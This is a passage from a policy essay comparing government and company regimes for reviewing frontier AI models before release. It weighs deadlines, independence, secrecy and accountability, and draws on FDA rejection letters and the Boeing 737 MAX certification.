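Suppose CAISI had two teams, each needing the full 30 days of a 30-day deadline to test a model. If three developers submitted models in the same week, one of them could release its model untested a month later. A developer with something to hide would have good reason to submit when CAISI was busiest. Khan argues more generally that the rule is weakest when the agency is most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

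OpenAI's design has some merits. Officials would have no power to hold a model back for political reasons, as developers feared they would after the Fable 5 order. CAISI would also have to publish its findings, so the public would learn far more from it than it does now. A company that released a model against CAISI's published advice would have to explain itself to customers, journalists and eventually a court, since OpenAI does not ask for blanket protection from lawsuits. That may be enough for most dangers, but Khan considers it the plan's weakest point for the gravest ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. Anthropic's competing proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

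Timing would matter as much as design. The state duties are already law, and California's are in force, but CAISI would first have to work out how to measure some of the risks OpenAI wants it to test for, such as loss of control. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws years before the federal tests work. Her example is a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, for which officials have still not settled what counts as a reportable incident. Congress could avoid such a gap by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had shown it could finish its tests on time.

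## How the designs compare

In August 2026 Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, published five questions for judging the framework that the White House had just decided to keep private. She considers it reasonable for a government to review powerful models before release. Her concern is whether officials follow a process that others can predict and check, or simply do as they see fit. She thinks a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer these questions:

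1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public be told, and when?

De Mooy wrote these for a government that can hold a model back, so they don't fully fit some designs. For example, a company that reviews its own model has no need to appeal.

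| Design | Who decides on release | What makes a model covered | Time limit | Who gets early access | How to challenge a decision | What the public learns | Review risk that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford board (2022) | The developer, after the board's advice | The developer lists it in a call for proposals | None described | Researchers with approved proposals | No appeal described | When the developer departs from the advice | None, as nobody appears to have set it up |
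| OpenAI's internal review | The chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse the decision | It might reach a published danger threshold | None | Whoever OpenAI chooses | Outsiders have only the courts | Results and reasons for major releases | Opacity: OpenAI barely explained why it held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic has it on the report's cut-off date | None | Whoever Anthropic chooses | METR can publicly dispute findings and redactions | A redacted report, sometimes with METR's opinion | Unequal access: Project Glasswing had no published criteria |
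| CAISI and UK AISI | The developer | The developer submits it | None known | Whoever the developer chooses | Nothing to appeal, as testers cannot block | Some British results, but apparently no new American ones | Political discretion: officials reportedly stopped CAISI's reports |
| June 2026 suspension | The commerce secretary | No published test | None; the controls lasted 18 days | Organisations on a government list | A lawsuit, which had barely begun | Leaked letters, but no official evidence | Opacity, and customers lost a working product |
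| Executive Order 14409 | Formally the developer, though officials cleared GPT-5.6 | It passes a secret cyber threshold | 30 days, with no published rule for expiry | Partners that developer and government choose together | No appeal | Almost nothing official | Unequal access: officials briefed large companies first |
| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission can later seek a withdrawal | It poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | No wait before release | Whoever the developer chooses | A hearing, then the Court of Justice | Summaries, where needed | Opacity: outside researchers revealed the RubyGems incident |
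| State laws and audits | The developer | Training took over 10^26 operations; heavier duties start above $500 million in revenue | No wait before release | Whoever the developer chooses | The developer can defend itself in court | Redacted frameworks and release reports | None documented so far |

Only the EU and the states give developers a numerical threshold they can check before training a model. Only Executive Order 14409 limits how long a government may have exclusive access to a model, and De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 case left it unclear when that period starts and what justifies an extension. Ten weeks after she published her questions, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed as unresolved which models the American framework covers.

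None of the designs includes published criteria for early access to a commercial model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that NIST write such criteria for the federal review, based on what an organisation does. A company that maintains software for water systems could then show that it qualifies, even if federal officials had not heard of it.

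No leak from any of these reviews is publicly known. That is weak evidence that the reviews are secure, since a successful spy would keep quiet, and Meta's LLaMA weights leaked through a simpler scheme for giving researchers access. But so far, secrecy and official discretion have caused more documented trouble than leaks have.

### Secret tests and public criteria

A reviewer can publish its criteria without revealing its methods of assessment. De Mooy gives the example of export control. For decades, the US government has published thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer performance, so that companies can work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

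OpenAI handles this tradeoff best, because it publishes descriptions of its High and Critical levels and keeps its tests partly private. But those descriptions are less precise than a measure like key length. People may disagree about whether a model can attack "well-protected" systems, and OpenAI settles such disagreements about its own models.

A threshold based on computing power is more precise but a weaker indicator of danger. De Mooy would use it only as a first screen, because developers can train a model just below the threshold, and cheap further training can add dangerous abilities later. Better methods also make a fixed threshold less effective. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and a 10^26 threshold would not require a review of the new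 model.

In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed to the White House that developers be selected for review instead of individual models. A system's abilities now depend on the model, the software around it and the computing power it uses, so a review of one model can miss what the whole system can do. A developer-based review would be simple to run, but a new laboratory with one very dangerous model might not be on the list. The state laws combine the two approaches with a computing threshold and a revenue threshold.

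### Independence and access

The people with the best access to a model usually work for the company that built it. A reviewer is useful only if it both finds a danger and tells someone who can act, so the share of dangers that reach a decision-maker is

share found × share passed on.

An outsider who finds 40% of the dangers and discloses all of them reveals as many as an insider who finds 80% and discloses half. More access therefore doesn't help much if the reviewer has to withhold findings in return.

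Anthropic's arrangement with METR does best here so far, because it gives employee-like access to an evaluator that has disagreed with the company in public. That access is not secure, though, because Anthropic can end the arrangement. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to access, but it has not yet reported a formal evaluation, so nobody knows how well its staff would use that right.

### Speed and depth

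Executive Order 14409 does best on speed, at least on paper, because it lets the government examine a model before anyone else outside the company, but for no more than 30 days. This limit also makes the review less thorough.

How much depth a month-long review loses depends on what the reviewers are looking for. If they need T days on average to find a particular flaw, and are equally likely to find it on each day they keep looking, the chance that they find it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/T).

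| Average time needed to find the flaw | Found within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 86% | 95% |
| 120 days | 22% | 39% | 53% |

The longer periods are realistic options. The White House considered 90 days before it settled on 30. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November. The bill would make reviews compulsory and allow 30 days plus a possible 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which should take longer to test for than cyberattacks alone.

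For the easier flaw in this example, a second month of testing raises the share of cases caught by 23 percentage points, and a third month by only nine. For the harder flaw, reviewers would still miss almost half the cases after three months, and holding the model for a year would be extremely costly. Reviewers of a hosted model can avoid much of this problem by continuing to test after release, since the developer can still withdraw the model. If the weights are downloadable, reviewers have to do the slow testing before release.

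### Discretion and predictability

Fixed rules will sometimes fail to cover a danger that officials face. Officials who aren't bound by rules can deal with it immediately, but they can also punish a company they dislike. The EU handles this tradeoff best because the Commission has broad powers to seek a withdrawal but must follow published procedures when using them, and a court can overturn its fines. However, the EU can't act as quickly in an emergency as the American officials who suspended Fable 5 could.

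Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) uses a hypothetical to show the danger of discretion. If officials don't publish the criteria for trusted partners, they could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, without the public finding out. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this. The think tank opposes the administration on most issues, but it concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto.

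The present arrangement also has critics on the right. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The same article reports that companies that officials haven't briefed may not volunteer for a review because they don't know what it involves. If a voluntary review is too unpredictable, the developers whose participation matters most could therefore stay out.

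### Does security require secrecy?

Security is a good reason to hide test questions and unfixed weaknesses. A Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, offers another reason for secrecy. It argues that the real purpose of the federal review is to give the government a head start on attacking and defending computer systems, and that any government would want to keep this private.

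He may be right about the purpose, but giving the government a head start is different from protecting the public. If officials hold back a product so that spies can use it first, the company and its customers are made to wait for the sake of an intelligence operation, and they should at least know how long the delay will last.

It is much harder to justify hiding the threshold or a review's existence, length or outcome. Developers often announce reviews themselves, and De Mooy would let officials classify specific technical findings but not a review's existence, length or outcome.

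The best reply is that a review's outcome alone can reveal a weakness. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious hole in their safeguards, and that reviewers extend the review for 80% of those models and 10% of the others. Of every 1,000 models, 80 with a hole and 90 without one would get an extension. An attacker who learns that a model's review was extended can raise the estimated chance of a hole from 10% to 47% (80 out of 170), and so has more reason to spend the next month looking for one. The attacker can start immediately if the developer already sells an older model with the same safeguards.

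This drawback applies to publishing a review's duration as well as its outcome. But it lasts only until the developer repairs the flaw, so it justifies a delay in publishing, not permanent secrecy. When the model comes out, officials could announce that it was reviewed. They could then publish the review's length and outcome once the flaw is repaired or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Without that deadline, they could keep a result secret for years by saying that the repair isn't finished.

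The delay also has to be the same for every model. If officials published good results immediately and delayed only the bad ones, anyone could infer that a model with no published result had done badly.

Delay makes the information less useful. In its lawsuit over the framework, Protect Democracy (2026) argued that the value of the records it wanted "is measured in weeks", partly because new models were already going through the review. That argument is strongest for the rules, which reveal no weakness in any particular model and which officials can publish immediately. When the government suspends a model people already use, as it did with Fable 5, hiding the outcome is pointless because every customer can see it.

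Worries about hackers can also be used to argue against publishing findings that would do little to help anyone attack a power station, such as how often a model gives worse answers to one group of people. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), warns that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

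### Rejection letters for drugs

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides not to approve a drug application as it stands, it sends the company a "complete response letter" with its reasons. On 10 July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 of these letters from 2020 to 2024. But Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most were already public and all concerned drugs the agency later approved.

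On 4 September the FDA went considerably further, releasing 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promising to publish new ones promptly. According to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), the public had never before had access to such letters for unapproved drugs. RAPS (2025), a society for drug regulation professionals, says the companies had given up on all 89 products, which would make the release somewhat less bold. It also quotes a lawyer's concern that prompt publication may break the FDA's own disclosure rules.

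The FDA published its rejection letters to stop companies from misrepresenting its decisions, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Publishes Over 200 Complete Response Letters in Bid for Transparency* (2025). MedPath's *FDA Publishes Over 200 Drug Rejection Letters in Historic Transparency Initiative* cites a 2015 FDA analysis, which found that companies left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness when they announced a rejection.

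When a reviewer keeps its reasons secret, the company chooses which reasons the public hears. An AI developer that postpones a model after a confidential government test can likewise choose how to explain the delay.

The July letters cover only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so they contain no information about drugs that never reached patients. An AI reviewer would leave the same gap if it published its reasons for a refusal only when it later passed the model.

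Drug approval is more open than secret AI reviews, but some of that openness is recent. The analogy is also limited because a letter explaining how a model broke into a bank might help criminals, while a letter saying that a drug trial was too small would not. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine without approval, so the FDA has to make a formal decision, which can be published. Most AI reviews produce only advice, and a developer can postpone a launch without receiving a refusal.

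### Borrowed reviewers and the 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator borrows reviewers from the company it regulates. The aircraft entered service in 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 157, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts.

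The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing employees called authorised representatives. This was lawful, and Good Morning America reports that Congress had required the delegation programme. The employees were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that this arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest, and that FAA managers had rejected safety concerns from their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

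The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the final report, released on 16 September 2020 after an 18-month investigation (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)). One finding especially relevant to AI concerns an authorised representative who had the access and skill to notice a problem. According to Business Jet Traveler, the representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the company did not change the design adequately.

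For AI evaluators inside a company, the right to report directly to someone outside it matters as much as a company laptop. METR is better placed than Boeing's representatives were because Anthropic doesn't pay METR's staff. But Boeing's representatives acted for a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft, while METR doesn't act for a regulator with that kind of power. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 resemble Boeing's representatives in one respect, which is that the company under review pays them.

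Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, described the aircraft as "compliant and not safe". An audit that checks only whether a developer followed its own rules could likewise pass an unsafe model.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Two crashes don't prove that delegation is always worse than having the regulator do everything itself, and such a regulator might have too few engineers to do the work well. Investigators also have long experience of studying aviation accidents one by one, while a model may do harm in thousands of small ways that nobody connects to it. The FAA already had the power to do the work it delegated, but the US government has no general power to approve AI models, so its reviewers depend on developers' cooperation from the start.

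### Keeping secrets and answering for them

A government that keeps its evidence secret can still explain itself to outsiders, most directly by letting those with security clearances read everything. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government. That is true of most of them, but the Federation of American Scientists identifies some that could check the government's work, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These are federally funded research centres with secure buildings and cybersecurity experts, and their contracts restrict their work for others.

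At present, the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models pass it. Under the Federation's proposal, the centres would assess models and government agencies would keep the final decision. The assessors would be independent of developers but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate the centres. Having the centres also report to congressional committees would help reduce that dependence.

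A redaction log lists each passage that officials removed, with the type of information and the reason for removing it. Without revealing the secret, it lets readers see how much officials removed and whether it concerned, for example, a weapon or the officials' own mistakes. Readers can then object to a particular redaction. American courts often require such a list, called a Vaughn index, in lawsuits over government records. METR's November assessment of Anthropic did much the same thing with a table of evidence it could and could not discuss.

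Written reasons are useful even while secret, because officials who record them when they decide can't quietly invent better ones later. De Mooy would limit a review to five possible results: release, release with conditions, release to a limited group, a fixed delay while officials gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to explain each result in writing, citing published standards. An appeals body could then compare the explanation with the evidence.

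Under release by default, a developer can release the model when the deadline passes unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. This prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. Gottheimer's bill has a similar rule. Like OpenAI's plan for CAISI, it could let an untested model through because the reviewer is overworked. A sensible compromise would let the developer offer a hosted version at the deadline but require it to withhold the weights until the review is complete.

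Yearly statistics on the number of models, the length of reviews and their outcomes would show whether reviews usually finished within 30 days. They would be less useful for assessing the reviewers' judgement, because so few models are involved. If officials reviewed twelve models in a year and restricted none, their underlying rate of restriction could still be as high as 22%, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of restricting none of the twelve (0.78^12). Several years of figures would be more informative, particularly if officials also recorded which models caused serious incidents after release.

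De Mooy wants the reviewing authority to keep a public log of any waivers or extensions, and to notify an inspector general or Congress whenever it misses a required report. An inspector general investigates a government agency from within and can report its failures to Congress. One with the right clearance could read the tests, the reasons and the redactions together, which no journalist can do. But a president can dismiss inspectors general, so notifying Congress as well would be safer. If the authority keeps failing to report, De Mooy wants its power to review models to expire unless Congress renews it.
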